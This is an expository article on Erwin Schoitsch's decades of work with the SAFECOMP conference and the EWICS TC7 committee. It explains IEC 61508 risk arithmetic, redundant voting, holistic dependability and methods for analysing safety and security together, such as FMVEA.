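# Erwin Schoitsch's role in SAFECOMP and the EWICS TC7 safety community

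## The EWICS TC7 committee, the SAFECOMP conference and Erwin Schoitsch

SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, is a yearly meeting for people who build, study or certify computers whose failure can injure someone. Technical Committee 7 of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS TC7), a group of specialists in reliability, safety and security, started it in 1979 and still oversees it. Erwin Schoitsch, an Austrian engineer, has helped run the conference since at least 1989 as a proceedings editor, committee member, chair and workshop organiser.

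### The committee and the Stuttgart meeting

EWICS aims to help industry build programmable systems economically and efficiently through education, the exchange of information, and standards and guidelines, according to CIPedia's *EWICS*. TC7 took on the part of this work that deals with failure and danger. Its members were technical experts from all over Europe, and at least some of its money came from the Commission of the European Communities. M. Carpentier, a director general at the Commission, wrote in a foreword to Redmill's *Dependability of Critical Computer Systems* (1989) that the Commission had sponsored the committee since 1978. In 1995 the Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the SAFECOMP conference together with TC7, according to CORDIS's *Safecomp'95* (1995).

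The first SAFECOMP took place in Stuttgart on 16–18 May 1979. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) announced it in its newsletter, *NL 1979_1* (1979), as an IFAC workshop on the "Safety of Computer Control Systems". The workshop covered applications in railways, aircraft landing and nuclear plants. One paper, by S. Bologna, E. de Agostino and colleagues, reported on designing and validating the software of a reactor protection system. Rudolf Lauber edited the proceedings, published as *Safety of computer control systems* (1980).

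Sandro Bologna (2016) recalled the meeting decades later in *CFP*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Bologna named Lauber, Wolfgang Ehrenberger and Robert Taylor among the other founders, and remembered that the idea was to bring industry and academia together to discuss real problems.

### Dependability, functional safety and IEC 61508

CORDIS quotes Schoitsch's definition of a dependable system as one that people can justifiably rely on throughout its life and under all possible conditions of use. Dependability covers safety, reliability, availability, maintainability, survivability and security, and designers have to find the right mixture for each application. These qualities can conflict. For example, a shutdown system that stops a chemical plant whenever a sensor reading flickers is very safe, but it keeps the plant from producing anything. In the opening paper of Górski's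 *SAFECOMP '93* (1993), Tom Anderson of the University of Newcastle upon Tyne argued that if safety really were paramount, the proper course would almost always be to leave the system unbuilt, or at least switched off.

Functional safety is a narrower idea, covering only the protection that depends on control and shutdown functions working correctly. For example, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat may have a computer that controls the cooling and a separate system that closes the feed valve if the temperature passes a limit. Both contribute to functional safety. A thick vessel wall also protects the staff, but it is not part of functional safety because it protects them without performing a control or shutdown function.

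IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), dates from the late 1990s. The older approach was to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. Ladkin (2011) explains in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that the new approach was to quantify the risk and reduce it until it was acceptable.

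Suppose the reactor's control computer loses control of the temperature once in ten years, and the owners will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, because 1/10 × 1/2,000 = 1/20,000. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels. This shutdown system falls in level 3, which covers one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000. Level 4 is ten times stricter, and nobody may claim better than one in 100,000 for a single system. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, gave once in ten years as the lowest failure rate that the draft standard let anyone claim for a control system not itself built to the standard.

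This arithmetic suits parts that wear out at random but is much less help with mistakes. Brazendale, who worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, described a chemical plant where a reactor gas valve opened unexpectedly, ruptured a vent line and released noxious gas. Somebody had left out a ground connection on an interface card, so the card had no unique address and responded to a command that the control system had sent to a different card. The fault had been there since the plant started up six years earlier, but it took a particular combination of plant states to trigger it. Of the 34 incidents that the HSE analysed, 44 per cent had their primary cause in the specification and another 21 per cent in changes after commissioning, though Brazendale conceded that the sample was too small to be statistically significant.

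IEC 61508 also covers how people manage and carry out the work, from the first concept until the equipment goes out of use. For software, it has tables that grade techniques by integrity level. In the 1995 draft, formal methods (writing the specification in mathematical notation so engineers can reason about it rigorously) were "recommended" at levels 2 and 3 and "highly recommended" at level 4. Edition 2, from 2010, is the latest published, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts edition 3 in early 2027.

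### The guideline books

To use a table of techniques, engineers need to know what each technique is and how to apply it. TC7 had been writing advice on this for years. In 1985 it published a guideline on software development and system documentation through TÜV Rheinland, the German inspection organisation. Three books titled *Dependability of critical computer systems* followed between 1988 and 1990, the first two edited by Felix Redmill and the third by P. G. Bishop.

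The first book, Redmill's *Dependability of Critical Computer Systems 1* (1988), contains six texts, on documentation, system requirements, software development, hardware design and production, verification and validation, and specific techniques for verifying and validating software. Verification checks each stage of the work against the one before, and validation checks the finished system against what its users need. The hardware text is the longest, at 78 pages. Documentation comes first and takes up 69 pages, a quarter of the book, which is reasonable because an outside assessor has little else to judge by. The third book, Bishop's *Dependability of critical computer systems 3* (1990), is a directory of techniques.

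Checklists are a good example of the committee's subject matter. Part 7 of IEC 61508, the catalogue of techniques, cites TC7's second book in describing them. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), reproduces the text of 2000 unchanged. In the method it describes, an assessor works through a set of questions about the system at a given stage of its life. Most of the questions are general so that one list can serve many kinds of system, and the assessor has to interpret them for each case. For the reactor, that might mean ignoring questions about operator passwords and adding some about what the feed valve does when it loses air pressure. Answers should be short, from a small set such as pass, fail or inconclusive, with any long justification in a separate document.

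The weakness is that the result depends on the judgement of whoever picks the checklist. The remedy in Part 7 is to have the engineer record and justify the choice of checklist and every question added or judged superfluous. A second person can then review the work and should reach the same results unless they apply different criteria.

### How much of IEC 61508 came from TC7

Carpentier, writing the foreword for a sponsor that had helped to pay for the book, credited the guidelines with influencing international standards bodies but gave no example. The reference lists in Part 7 are better evidence. They include all three TC7 books, the 1985 guideline, the reactor protection paper from Stuttgart and a paper from SAFECOMP '83. Bishop's directory is cited most often, for at least eight techniques, including inspections, walk-throughs and static analysis. It is also one of four general references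 on software.

These citations show that the people who compiled Part 7 knew TC7's work and thought it worth recommending, but not that any requirement in the standard came from TC7. The citations are in informative annexes, and only the first three of the seven parts are normative, as *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* notes. The scope of Part 7 also includes a warning that its references are basic and may not represent the state of the art. G. J. Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* appears in the same lists almost as often as Bishop's directory, but that isn't a reason to call Myers an author of IEC 61508.

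Brazendale's history of the draft does not mention TC7. According to Brazendale, the HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, and the response to these revealed a demand for a general standard. Brazendale was writing from inside the HSE and may well have seen its part most clearly. TC7's ideas could also have reached the standard through members such as Schoitsch, who has worked on IEC 61508 since the 1980s, but shared membership does not prove influence. This evidence shows only that TC7 supplied part of the standard's background reading.

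### How TC7 steers SAFECOMP

The committee's hold on its own conference is much easier to document. SAFECOMP moves every year, and SAFECOMP's own list of venues already covered nine countries by the time of the sixteenth conference, in York in 1997. Local organisers change with the venue, and TC7 provides the continuity. The slides of the Stockholm organisers, KTH's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025), lay out the planning in order. (KTH is the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.)

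The Stockholm team began preparing while the choice of host was still a "pending decision". The slides leave out who made that decision, but the timeline shows EWICS meetings alongside the conferences, which is consistent with TC7 having made it. Early tasks included applying to use Stockholm's city hall, hiring an outside service provider and drawing up an offer for sponsors. The team then drafted a leaflet and a proposal for the international programme committee, which judges the papers.

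EWICS met on 16 September 2024, the day before that year's conference opened in Florence. The agenda included the programme committee, organising committee, sponsors and draft call for papers for the 2025 conference in Stockholm. TC7 appears to approve or object to the proposed names at this stage, before the call goes out. The programme committee met in April 2025, and the conference took place in September. EWICS held another all-day meeting on the Monday of the conference week, followed by a day of workshops and three days of the main programme. The calendar for Valencia in 2026, published in ERCIM News, was similar, with full papers due on 27 February and decisions on 24 April.

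A SAFECOMP general chair is responsible for the whole event, including the venue, finances and sponsors. A programme chair runs the reviewing and decides with the programme committee which papers to accept. One person can do both jobs, as in Poznań in 1993, when Janusz Górski chaired both the programme committee and the organising committee and edited the proceedings. The conference's workshop chair handles proposals for workshops, which take place the day before the main programme. Each workshop has its own chairs, who put together its programme. Schoitsch and Amund Skavhaug do this for DECSoS, the workshop on embedded and cyber-physical systems.

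A person's influence depends a good deal on their role. The chairs of a workshop can shape what it is about, while an ordinary member of the programme committee shares decisions with many others. In 1993 Schoitsch was one of 29 committee members, along with Lauber, Bologna, Ehrenberger and Redmill.

The membership of that committee has also been contentious. Bologna complained in 2016 that academics had come to predominate on it, and that industry's problems had grown faster than the solutions academics were offering. He was replying to Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld, who had described a row in the committee in 2008. Alberto Pasquini of the company Deep Blue had suggested that industrial papers were scarce because people in industry saw SAFECOMP as an academic conference with little relevance to them, which caused uproar among the academics. Ladkin checked the lists of past papers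 and found that they did come largely from universities and similar research laboratories.

Some members answered that the conference had asked for industrial papers and that the ones it got weren't very good. Ladkin and Jens Braband replied that company engineers write with lawyers and trade secrets in mind, so reviewers shouldn't necessarily apply the same criteria to their papers. In Ladkin's view, SAFECOMP had adjusted somewhat by 2016 but was "still heavily academic". Ladkin and Bologna were on the same side of this dispute, so their account is not impartial. The organisers counted an even split between academia and industry among attendees in 2025, but that doesn't show how many of the papers came from industry.

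### Schoitsch's career

Schoitsch comes from the applied research laboratories that lie between those two camps. He has worked in various positions for the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and its predecessors for more than 50 years; in 1993 his address was the Austrian Research Center Seibersdorf. For decades he developed safety-related systems for industry and research. In May 2001 he also became secretary general of the Austrian Association for Research in IT, according to AIT's *Austrian Association for Research in IT*. He retired in 2010 but kept working for AIT as a freelancer, mostly in large European projects with industrial partners. Recent ones include AI4CSM, on connected and shared cars, and AIMS5.0, on artificial intelligence in manufacturing. He usually handles standardisation, bringing existing standards into a project and taking its results back to the committees that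 write new ones. Those committees now deal with industrial cybersecurity, road vehicles, smart manufacturing, the trustworthiness of AI and the third edition of IEC 61508. He also sits on the Austrian bodies that nominate the country's experts to them.

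## From computer control to dependability, 1989 to 2005

SAFECOMP took place in Vienna on 5–7 December 1989 as a joint workshop of IFAC and the International Federation for Information Processing. Peter Kopacek, Robert Genser and Schoitsch edited the 149-page proceedings, *Safety of computer control systems 1989 (SAFECOMP '89)* (1989). The papers dealt with computers in transport, factories, power plants, and medical and emergency systems. They also addressed the newer problem of companies linking their computers over long distances to exchange trade documents or run production.

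Schoitsch was both an author and an editor in Vienna. His paper covered how practical experience gets into standards and how engineers then apply those standards, a subject he has worked on ever since. The date he joined TC7 is undocumented, and there is no record of him holding an office in it.

The 1990 proceedings still had "computer control systems" in their title. By Górski's 1993 volume, the meeting was called the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. Schoitsch's paper that year suits the wider name because it describes a system whose main goal was to stay available.

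### The Philips security system

Philips Industry decided in 1988 to replace its old alarm and control system, which guarded buildings and plants against break-ins and fire. Schoitsch's employer, the Austrian Research Center Seibersdorf, designed and built the new one. Philips insisted on ordinary Digital Equipment computers and Ethernet, with a limited budget and a fixed deadline. The designers couldn't buy special fault-tolerant hardware, so they ran copies of the same programs on several machines.

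Copies of a program are only useful if they all receive the same messages. Kuhn and Schoitsch (1993), in *Dependability of Scaleable, Distributed Systems*, explained why this was hard to ensure. Ethernet could send one message to every machine at once (a multicast), but messages sometimes got lost. The network software above it delivered messages reliably, but only to one known recipient at a time, and a program had no advance information about how many copies of itself were running.

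They used both. Each program regularly multicasts a short "hello", and its copies on other machines reply. The program lists the copies that answered and sends the real data to each in turn by the reliable route. It removes a copy from the list if a delivery fails or if several hellos go unanswered. One missed hello isn't enough, because a busy network may have lost it.

The price is time. If the sender needs t₀ to prepare a message, and copy i needs tᵢ to receive it plus a delay τᵢ for any retries, sending to n copies takes

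T = t₀ + (t₁ + τ₁) + … + (tₙ + τₙ).

At the speeds Kuhn and Schoitsch measured, sending 128 bytes to a single copy took about 17 milliseconds on their slowest computers and half a millisecond on their fastest. Another weakness is that if a sender crashes halfway down its list, only some copies get the message. Kuhn and Schoitsch acknowledged that Philips's restrictions had kept them from building a complete reliable multicast.

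Kuhn and Schoitsch also reported how the system had performed over ten system-years of use across six sites. Individual machines had gone down 83 times, 61 of them for maintenance. The system survived two disk crashes, and when a unit connecting it to the alarm equipment broke down, it kept working wherever there was a second line. But a single software failure in a central program stopped every machine at once, and the repair took 24 hours. The other stoppages of a whole system, 21 of them for maintenance, totalled 3.3 hours. They gave the availability as 99.95 per cent, although 27.3 hours of downtime in ten years works out closer to 99.97.

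### Redundancy and voting

The Philips system had redundancy, meaning more machines than it needed when everything worked. Redundancy is the usual way to get fault tolerance, which Chroust and Schoitsch (2008) define in *Choosing Basic Architectural Alternatives* as the ability to keep performing a required function despite faults.

The number of computers needed to survive a failure depends on how they fail. If a broken computer stops sending answers, two are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. Three are needed if a broken computer may send wrong answers, so that the other two can outvote it. In general, according to Wismüller's *Distributed Systems*, surviving k failures takes k + 1 computers in the first case and 2k + 1 in the second.

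Take the chemical reactor from the discussion of IEC 61508, whose shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. Suppose one computer on its own fails to close the feed valve on one demand in 100. The owners install three and have the valve close whenever at least two of them call for it. Now the system fails only when two or three computers are wrong together:

- exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000297
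- all three wrong: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That makes 0.000298, or about one demand in 3,400, so three computers that are each far too unreliable alone can meet the target by voting.

The multiplication is valid only if the computers fail independently. Suppose all three run the same program, with a mistake that makes it misread the temperature on one demand in 1,000. All three then make the same error, so the vote is unanimous and the valve stays open. The chance of failure rises to about 0.0013, or one in 770, which misses the target. Adding more computers would shrink the hardware part of that figure, but the one-in-1,000 chance of a program error would remain. The day-long stoppage of the Philips system looks like a failure of this kind, since the spare machines did not help.

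One remedy is diversity, where different teams write their own programs for the same task. This helps with programming slips, but much less when the specification is wrong, as it was in many of the HSE's incidents, because every team works from the same specification.

Another is to check the program itself more thoroughly. At the 1993 conference, Johannes Rainer of the Arsenal research centre in Vienna described trying this with analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns such as a variable that the program reads before assigning it a value. Some of the warnings were false alarms, so somebody who understood the code still had to judge each one. For example, the tools flagged variables that were assigned several values in a row without being read in between, although Rainer's review found the code correct.

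### Three European projects

By 1995 Schoitsch was writing about how to get good methods into use. Schoitsch (1995), in *Software Best Practices in Dependable Systems*, described three European-funded projects from the point of view of a small partner. ENCRESS linked national clubs of people interested in reliable and safe software, ESPITI trained companies to improve their software development, and OLOS was a research network on analysing hardware, software and people together. The paper mainly describes these projects and makes no single technical proposal like the one in 1993.

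Schoitsch presented the projects as part of a tradition that included the Commission's support for TC7's guidelines. He mistakenly wrote that the three guideline books had come out long before ESPRIT, the European research programme in information technology. ESPRIT began in 1984, and the first book appeared in 1988. He may have been thinking of the Commission's support for the committee, which was older than ESPRIT.

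SAFECOMP returned to Vienna on 23–25 October 1996. Seibersdorf organised the conference, according to the library record for *Computer safety reliability and security* (1997). Schoitsch edited the proceedings, *Safe Comp 96* (1997), alone, which is a clearer sign of his standing than the shared editorship of 1989. The 39 papers were still largely about formal methods, testing and railways, but the contents listed by RankDBLP also include two papers on human factors and one on whether a company's testing would satisfy a court. Three more covered the safety case for a British air traffic control centre, including one on what the work had meant for an Austrian supplier.

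A panel also discussed OLOS. Pasquini, Görke, Kanoun and colleagues (1996), in *An Holistic Approach to Dependability?*, observed that engineers had well-developed methods for particular fields and had come to accept that each method covered only part of the system. The panel asked how far these methods support or hinder each other.

### The holistic argument

Sonneck, Schoitsch and Strigini brought the subject back to SAFECOMP two years later, in Heidelberg, with *A Holistic View on the Dependability of Software-Intensive Systems* (1998). The paper almost certainly grew out of the OLOS project (1995 to 1998), in which Seibersdorf was a partner and Lorenzo Strigini was the contact at City University in London.

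Serious accidents in complex systems usually result from a mix of human mistakes and faults in the hardware and software, according to *OLOS*, the Centre for Software Reliability's summary of the project. Yet separate disciplines usually analyse the people, hardware and software in isolation, so they can miss the combinations that cause the worst accidents. In *Methods for Dependability Analysis of Software-Intensive Systems*, Sonneck therefore asks for an integrated assessment of the hardware (including pumps and valves as well as computers), the software, the people and the interaction between them.

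The reactor example shows what can go wrong with separate figures. Suppose the software specialist reports that the shutdown system fails on one demand in 2,000, and the human factors specialist reports that an operator watching the temperature misses one dangerous rise in ten. A manager multiplies the two figures and gets one in 20,000.

But the operator reads the temperature from a screen. If the screen gets its value from the same software that decides whether to close the valve, a fault that keeps the valve open may also make the screen show a normal temperature, so the operator has no reason to act. Suppose half of the shutdown failures are like this. The operator catches none of those and nine-tenths of the rest, so the combined failure probability is 1/2,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about one in 3,600. That is more than five times as bad as the manager thinks, even though both specialists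 were right about their own part. As with the three voting computers, somebody has multiplied probabilities that weren't independent.

Analysing hardware, software and operators jointly is difficult in practice. Failure rates for a valve come from records of many similar valves. A software fault has usually been in the program from the start and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. An operator's error rate depends on training, tiredness and the design of the screen. Combining these into one number requires assumptions about how the parts affect each other, and those assumptions are often the least certain part of the calculation.

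OLOS made only modest progress on this. Its aims included integrated methods of analysis, but the results the Centre for Software Reliability lists are young researchers working in partner institutions and a summer school in September 1998. Two years after the Heidelberg paper, Strigini still treated the matter as work to be done. In *Software reliability and dependability*, a roadmap for future research, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) called for a shift from software reliability to measures of dependability that matter to users of the complete system. The holistic argument is a good reason to distrust separate analyses, but in these years it did not give engineers a settled method to replace them.

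### ACRuDA and the certification of railway computers

Sonneck and Schoitsch (1999), in *Assessment and Certification of Safety-Critical Digital Architectures*, presented ACRuDA, a European project on how an independent assessor should judge the computer platforms that run safety-critical applications. CORDIS describes the assessor's task as writing an impartial report with enough information to show whether the product meets its safety requirements and to support a decision on certifying it.

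The project proposed a common method for doing this. The assessor examines the product and every representation of it, such as specifications and design documents, and must also understand how the developers worked. The assessment begins with a preliminary analysis and goes on to observation, theoretical study and experiments. No single source of evidence would be enough, because experiments can't cover every combination of inputs and a careful development process can still produce a faulty product.

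The project tried its method on three architectures. One was ELEKTRA, a railway signalling system whose two channels run different software, a form of diversity that three identical computers lack. Schoitsch already knew ELEKTRA well. He and six colleagues had described a real-time test environment for it at SAFECOMP '90, in work that the 1999 paper cites. This experience would have helped him understand the product, although a certifier would normally want the final judgement to come from someone who had not helped develop or test it.

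### One committee member among 33

The ACRuDA paper appeared at the 1999 conference in Toulouse. SAFECOMP's *About the Conference* lists 33 programme committee members, three of them Austrian: Schoitsch, Rainer and Genser, who had been Schoitsch's fellow editor in 1989. Karama Kanoun of the French laboratory LAAS was general chair, Alberto Pasquini of the Italian agency ENEA chaired the programme committee, and Gerd Rabe of the inspection company TÜV Nord chaired TC7.

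Schoitsch was therefore one of many people who chose the papers, and three others held the main offices. But he belonged to a fairly stable core. Twelve of the 33 members had also been on the committee in 1993, including Bologna, Ehrenberger, Redmill and Górski, while Kanoun and Rabe had moved from ordinary membership to a chair. The same group also met through the European projects. LAAS and ENEA were both partners in OLOS, Kanoun and Pasquini had been on the 1996 panel, and ENCRESS was one of the sponsors in Toulouse.

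Members of this group also ran sessions. Schoitsch chaired one on reactive systems in Poznań in 1993 and another in Heidelberg in 1998, which had two papers on railway signalling and one on fault-tolerant electronics in cars. A session chair introduces speakers and manages the discussion, so these appointments show that the organisers trusted him but are weak evidence of his influence on the programme.

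### Between the committee and the standard

Schoitsch had been working on IEC 61508 since the 1980s, but there is no record of which passages he wrote. His talks are better evidence of what he did with the standard once it existed.

In April 2000 Schoitsch gave an overview of IEC 61508 at ifabo, a trade event. The title, *Überblick über IEC 6 1508, den Standard für Funktionale Sicherheit* (2000), continues with a reference to software-dependent, "embedded" systems. He presented *The Key Messages of the Standard on Functional Safety* (2001) at a TC7 workshop on 27–29 June 2001. TC7's books had been among the references for the standard, and Schoitsch, one of its developers, was now explaining it to the committee. In 2003 EWICS TC7's *Co-located and Coordinated Event* listed developing standards and guidelines among the committee's activities, along with exchanging technical knowledge between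 members. In principle, a member who also worked on the standard could take engineers' complaints about it back to the people revising it, though the record of the 2001 talk does not show whether that happened.

Schoitsch also reported on the conference at home, giving a talk in November 2003 on that year's results, *Ergebnisse der Safecomp 2003 (Overview)* (2003). The 2003 programme had included papers on assessing bought-in software, the dependability of technology in people's homes and a safety lifecycle for neural networks. In June 2004 he spoke to two working groups of the Austrian Computer Society, one on software quality and reliability and the other on IT security. *Dependability* (2004) covered safety and security in complex embedded systems, which he described in the subtitle as "different worlds" that meet.

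## Embedded and cyber-physical systems, 2006 to 2017

Two years after that talk, Schoitsch helped start a workshop on embedded systems, the computers built into larger devices such as cars. The workshop grew out of co-operation between TC7 and a working group of the European Research Consortium for Informatics and Mathematics (ERCIM). Amund Skavhaug of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim has chaired it with him since at least 2007.

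The first workshop, in 2006, was called "Dependability Issues of Networked Embedded Systems". Schoitsch reported that its topics ranged from the joint design of hardware and software to certification and the use of bought-in components. Attendance was free because DECOS (Dependable Embedded Components and Systems), an EU Sixth Framework Programme project, sponsored the event.

The ERCIM group was a partner in DECOS, responsible for publicising the project's results. ERCIM News (2007) listed six events for the group that year, including SAFECOMP in Nuremberg, and called the workshops "excellent opportunities to advertise both ERCIM and the DECOS project". According to CORDIS, the Nuremberg workshop also covered co-operative systems for managing road traffic, the subject of another European project, COOPERS.

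### From "embedded" to "systems-of-systems"

By the Naples conference of 2011, the "Dependable Embedded Systems Workshop" had become the "Dependable Cyber-physical Systems Workshop". Schoitsch and Skavhaug explained the change in the 2014 workshop volume of *Computer safety reliability and security*. They wanted more emphasis on physics and mechatronics, and on how these systems interact with an unpredictable environment. For example, a brake controller is an embedded system because it sits inside a car, and the term "cyber-physical" also draws attention to conditions outside the car, such as a wet road.

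The environment matters for security too. In his paper for the 2012 workshop, published in that year's volume of *Computer safety reliability and security*, Roberto Vigo of the Technical University of Denmark pointed out that an attacker can affect such a system without breaking into it, by changing what the sensors measure. If somebody packed ice around the chemical reactor's temperature sensor, the shutdown computer would work correctly but leave the feed valve open.

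In 2014 the workshop added "Systems-of-systems" to its name and became DECSoS. The term covers systems that can run independently but join up for a time to achieve a larger goal, such as power plants on a smart grid, or cars that exchange data with each other and with the road. The chairs said they added it because co-operation between systems, together with the interplay of safety and security, created new problems for verification and certification. The 2011 programme already had a session on the subject, where Schoitsch spoke about what engineers can learn from regional disasters about assessing the risk of such systems as a whole.

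The names also changed along with research funding. In 2006 Schoitsch described embedded systems as a target of the EU's Seventh Framework Programme, and in 2014 he and Skavhaug described cyber-physical systems as a target of its successor, Horizon 2020. The real reasons for the names may still be technical, but many of the workshop's papers came from EU projects, so its organizers had an obvious interest in using the funders' terms.

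### SAFECOMP 2010 in Vienna

SAFECOMP returned to Vienna on 14–17 September 2010, and Schoitsch again edited the proceedings alone. Springer's page for the 2010 volume of *Computer safety reliability and security* lists him only as editor, not as a chair.

The emphasis that year was on critical embedded systems. According to the preface, reproduced in the catalogue record for *Computer safety reliability and security*, engineers were moving more and more tasks from hardware to software, and people often underestimated or exaggerated the risks. The main problem was to stay dependable while coping with complexity, new failure modes and the management of resources. The preface traces this problem to three developments:

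- **Smaller features on chips.** A tiny memory cell holds little charge, so a stray particle can flip its value more easily.
- **Multi-core processors.** Two programs on different cores may compete for the same memory, so one can make the other late even though neither contains a mistake.
- **Many variants of one product.** A manufacturer that sells hundreds of versions of a car can't test every version equally well.

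*Computer safety reliability and security* contains 34 papers in eleven sessions, plus three keynote abstracts. Several papers addressed problems raised in the preface, including one on detecting hardware errors in software and others on managing product variants. Cars had become a prominent application, and two papers dealt with automotive safety cases. One was a guide to "surviving" a safety case under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. One session covered power grids and another covered aerospace, while individual papers discussed reactor protection software, a therapeutic robot for disabled children and software testing by people with autism. Schoitsch wrote one of the papers with Thomas Gruber and Egbert Althammer, on field tests of a co-operative traffic management system.

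Security was still a small part of the programme. One session, with two papers, had "security" in its title, and Eric Luiijf gave a keynote on process control security.

### How networks connected safety and security

The idea that the two fields belonged together predates 2010. In an invited talk at SAFECOMP, *Why Safety and Security should and will merge*, Pfitzmann (2004) said that computer systems used to be safety-critical or security-critical, if either, but that more and more of them would be both.

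Security at a water or power plant without outside connections could consist of guards and fences. Frank Ortmeier, who edited the 2012 workshop volume with Peter Daniel, wrote in its preface that physical protection was no longer sufficient once such systems were widely connected.

A network connection can also invalidate a safety calculation. The reactor's figure of one explosion in 20,000 years was based on the temperature rising dangerously only once in ten years. If an intruder reaches the control computer over a network and causes a dangerous rise every day, the owners should expect an explosion after about 2,000 days, or five and a half years. This is true even though the shutdown system is untouched and still fails on only one demand in 2,000. Ladkin (2016), in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, pointed out more generally that even perfect, uncompromised safety functions can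 leave an unacceptable risk from intruders.

Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell, a keynote speaker in Vienna, was less convinced that security added much. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Driscoll (2016) argued that where safety requirements are extremely strict, bad luck can produce anything a human adversary can, and that a system correctly designed for safety therefore already covers the attacks that matter for safety, except co-ordinated attacks on independent components.

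That exception is large because a co-ordinated attack could make all three of the reactor's voting computers fail together. Driscoll was also talking about failure probabilities of around one in ten million or lower, and many systems, including the reactor in the example, have much looser targets.

### Why safety and security "haven't married (yet)"

Schoitsch was the last of five authors on *Five Major Reasons Why Safety and Security Haven't Married (Yet)*, a short article by Amorim, Schneider and colleagues published in ERCIM News in 2015. It begins with an assumption made in all the relevant safety standards, that developers fully know how and where people will use a system. That assumption fails for a cyber-physical system that connects to other companies' products after it has left the factory. There was also no established method for safety and security co-engineering (designing against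 accidents and attacks together), partly because the safety community had grown up around embedded systems and the security community around information systems.

Their first reason is that safety and security engineers treat the user differently. Safety engineers deal with honest mistakes, so they can make the user part of the protection, for example by giving an operator an emergency stop button. Security engineers have to distrust the user, who may be the attacker.

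Risk is also harder to quantify in security than in safety. A manufacturer can count how often valves stick and derive a safety integrity level from the result. But Amorim and colleagues considered it impossible to meaningfully measure the likelihood of an attempted attack, not least because an attacker's motivation may change.

Once engineers have found an unacceptable safety risk, they must reduce it to an acceptable level and argue convincingly that they have done so. How much security an information system needs is largely a business decision, in which a company compares the cost of protection with the money it might lose. Amorim and colleagues called safety "always non-negotiable", which seems too strong. The reactor's owners negotiated the figure of one explosion in 20,000 years, and it became binding only afterwards.

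The fourth reason is time. A safety engineer would ideally never change a system after delivery, but security gets worse with age as computers become faster and attackers find new weaknesses, so a system may need an update the day after it goes into production. This is probably the most awkward conflict in practice, because every update changes software that an assessor has already examined, but waiting for a new assessment leaves the weakness unfixed.

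The last reason is the use of bought-in components. Wide use of a component helps safety because engineers know its flaws and failure rates. But it can harm security, because attackers can often study the published design and then exploit any weakness they find wherever the component is installed.

Amorim and colleagues were working on these problems in EMC², a European project on embedded multi-core systems. They were comparing the safety case under ISO 26262 with the "security target" of the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security. Both documents are meant to establish trust in a system, and the analysis of hazards in different driving situations resembles the description of threats. The project also aimed to develop certificates with conditions that systems could check as they connect. For example, a car might guarantee that it will pass on braking signals within a tenth of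 a second, provided that it can verify who sent them. They describe this as work in progress and give no results.

### Extending failure analysis to attacks

Schoitsch had already worked on a more concrete proposal, as the fourth of four authors. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* at the main SAFECOMP conference in Florence. They had found only a few security requirements in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, chiefly that engineers should analyse security threats as part of the hazard analysis. IEC 62443, the standard for industrial network security, did not cover safety.

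The American military developed failure mode and effects analysis in the 1950s. Engineers divide a system into components, list the ways each can fail (its failure modes), and work out the causes and effects. Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) extends this method to attacks, with a vulnerability in place of the failure cause and a threat mode in place of the failure mode. It also needs a threat agent, a person who might attack, because a vulnerability does no harm until somebody exploits it.

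For a car's brake controller, the analysis could go like this:

1. **Map the functions and connections.** The controller reads the wheel speeds and sets the brake pressure. It shares the car's internal network with a unit that has a mobile phone connection for remote diagnosis.
2. **List what can go wrong.** One failure mode is that a wheel-speed reading stops arriving. For attacks, the engineers go through six general threat modes from a scheme called STRIDE: spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering with data, repudiation (being able to deny an action), disclosure of information, denial of service and gaining unauthorised privileges. Here an attacker might pose as the wheel-speed sensor.
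3. **Find the effect and its severity.** False readings that the wheels have locked could make the controller release the brakes. That does nothing to a parked car but could be catastrophic on a motorway, so the engineers record the state of the system too.
4. **Look for causes.** The missing reading may come from a broken wire. The attack is possible if the controller has no means of checking who sent a message.
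5. **Estimate the probability.** Failure records may give a rate for the wire. For the attack, the engineers add up four scores from 1 to 3.

Two of the scores describe the attacker, motivation M and capabilities C. The other two describe the system. Reachability R is 3 for a public network, 2 for a private one and 1 for none. "Unusualness" U is, despite its name, highest for standard technology, which attackers are likely to know. The total lies between 4 and 12:

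attack score = (M + C) + (R + U).

Schmittner and colleagues gave a hacker who picks targets by chance M = 1 and C = 2. They gave a mobile connection R = 3 and U = 2, so a hacker who attacks the brakes over that connection scores 8. A determined insider with little technical skill has M = 3 and C = 1. The internal network has R = 2 and U = 2, so a mechanic who is such an insider and plugs into it also scores 8.

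6. **Set priorities.** The engineers consider the severity and the probability together, decide what to fix first and move on to the next component.

The estimate is rough, because it gives the mechanic and the hacker equal scores even though the mechanic can reach only cars that come into the workshop, while the hacker may be able to repeat the attack on every car of the same model. Removing the mobile connection would eliminate the hacker's remote route, but if the internal network were then the only way in, the score would fall by just one point, to 7.

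Schmittner and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Nobody had calibrated the attack scores against failure probabilities, so an engineer can't tell whether an attack that scores 8 is more likely than a broken wire. The scores rested on assumptions because there were few data. The best evidence the researchers could cite was an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro set up decoy industrial systems and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. They advised taking all such results "with a pinch of salt" and considered the method best suited to qualitative analysis early in a design.

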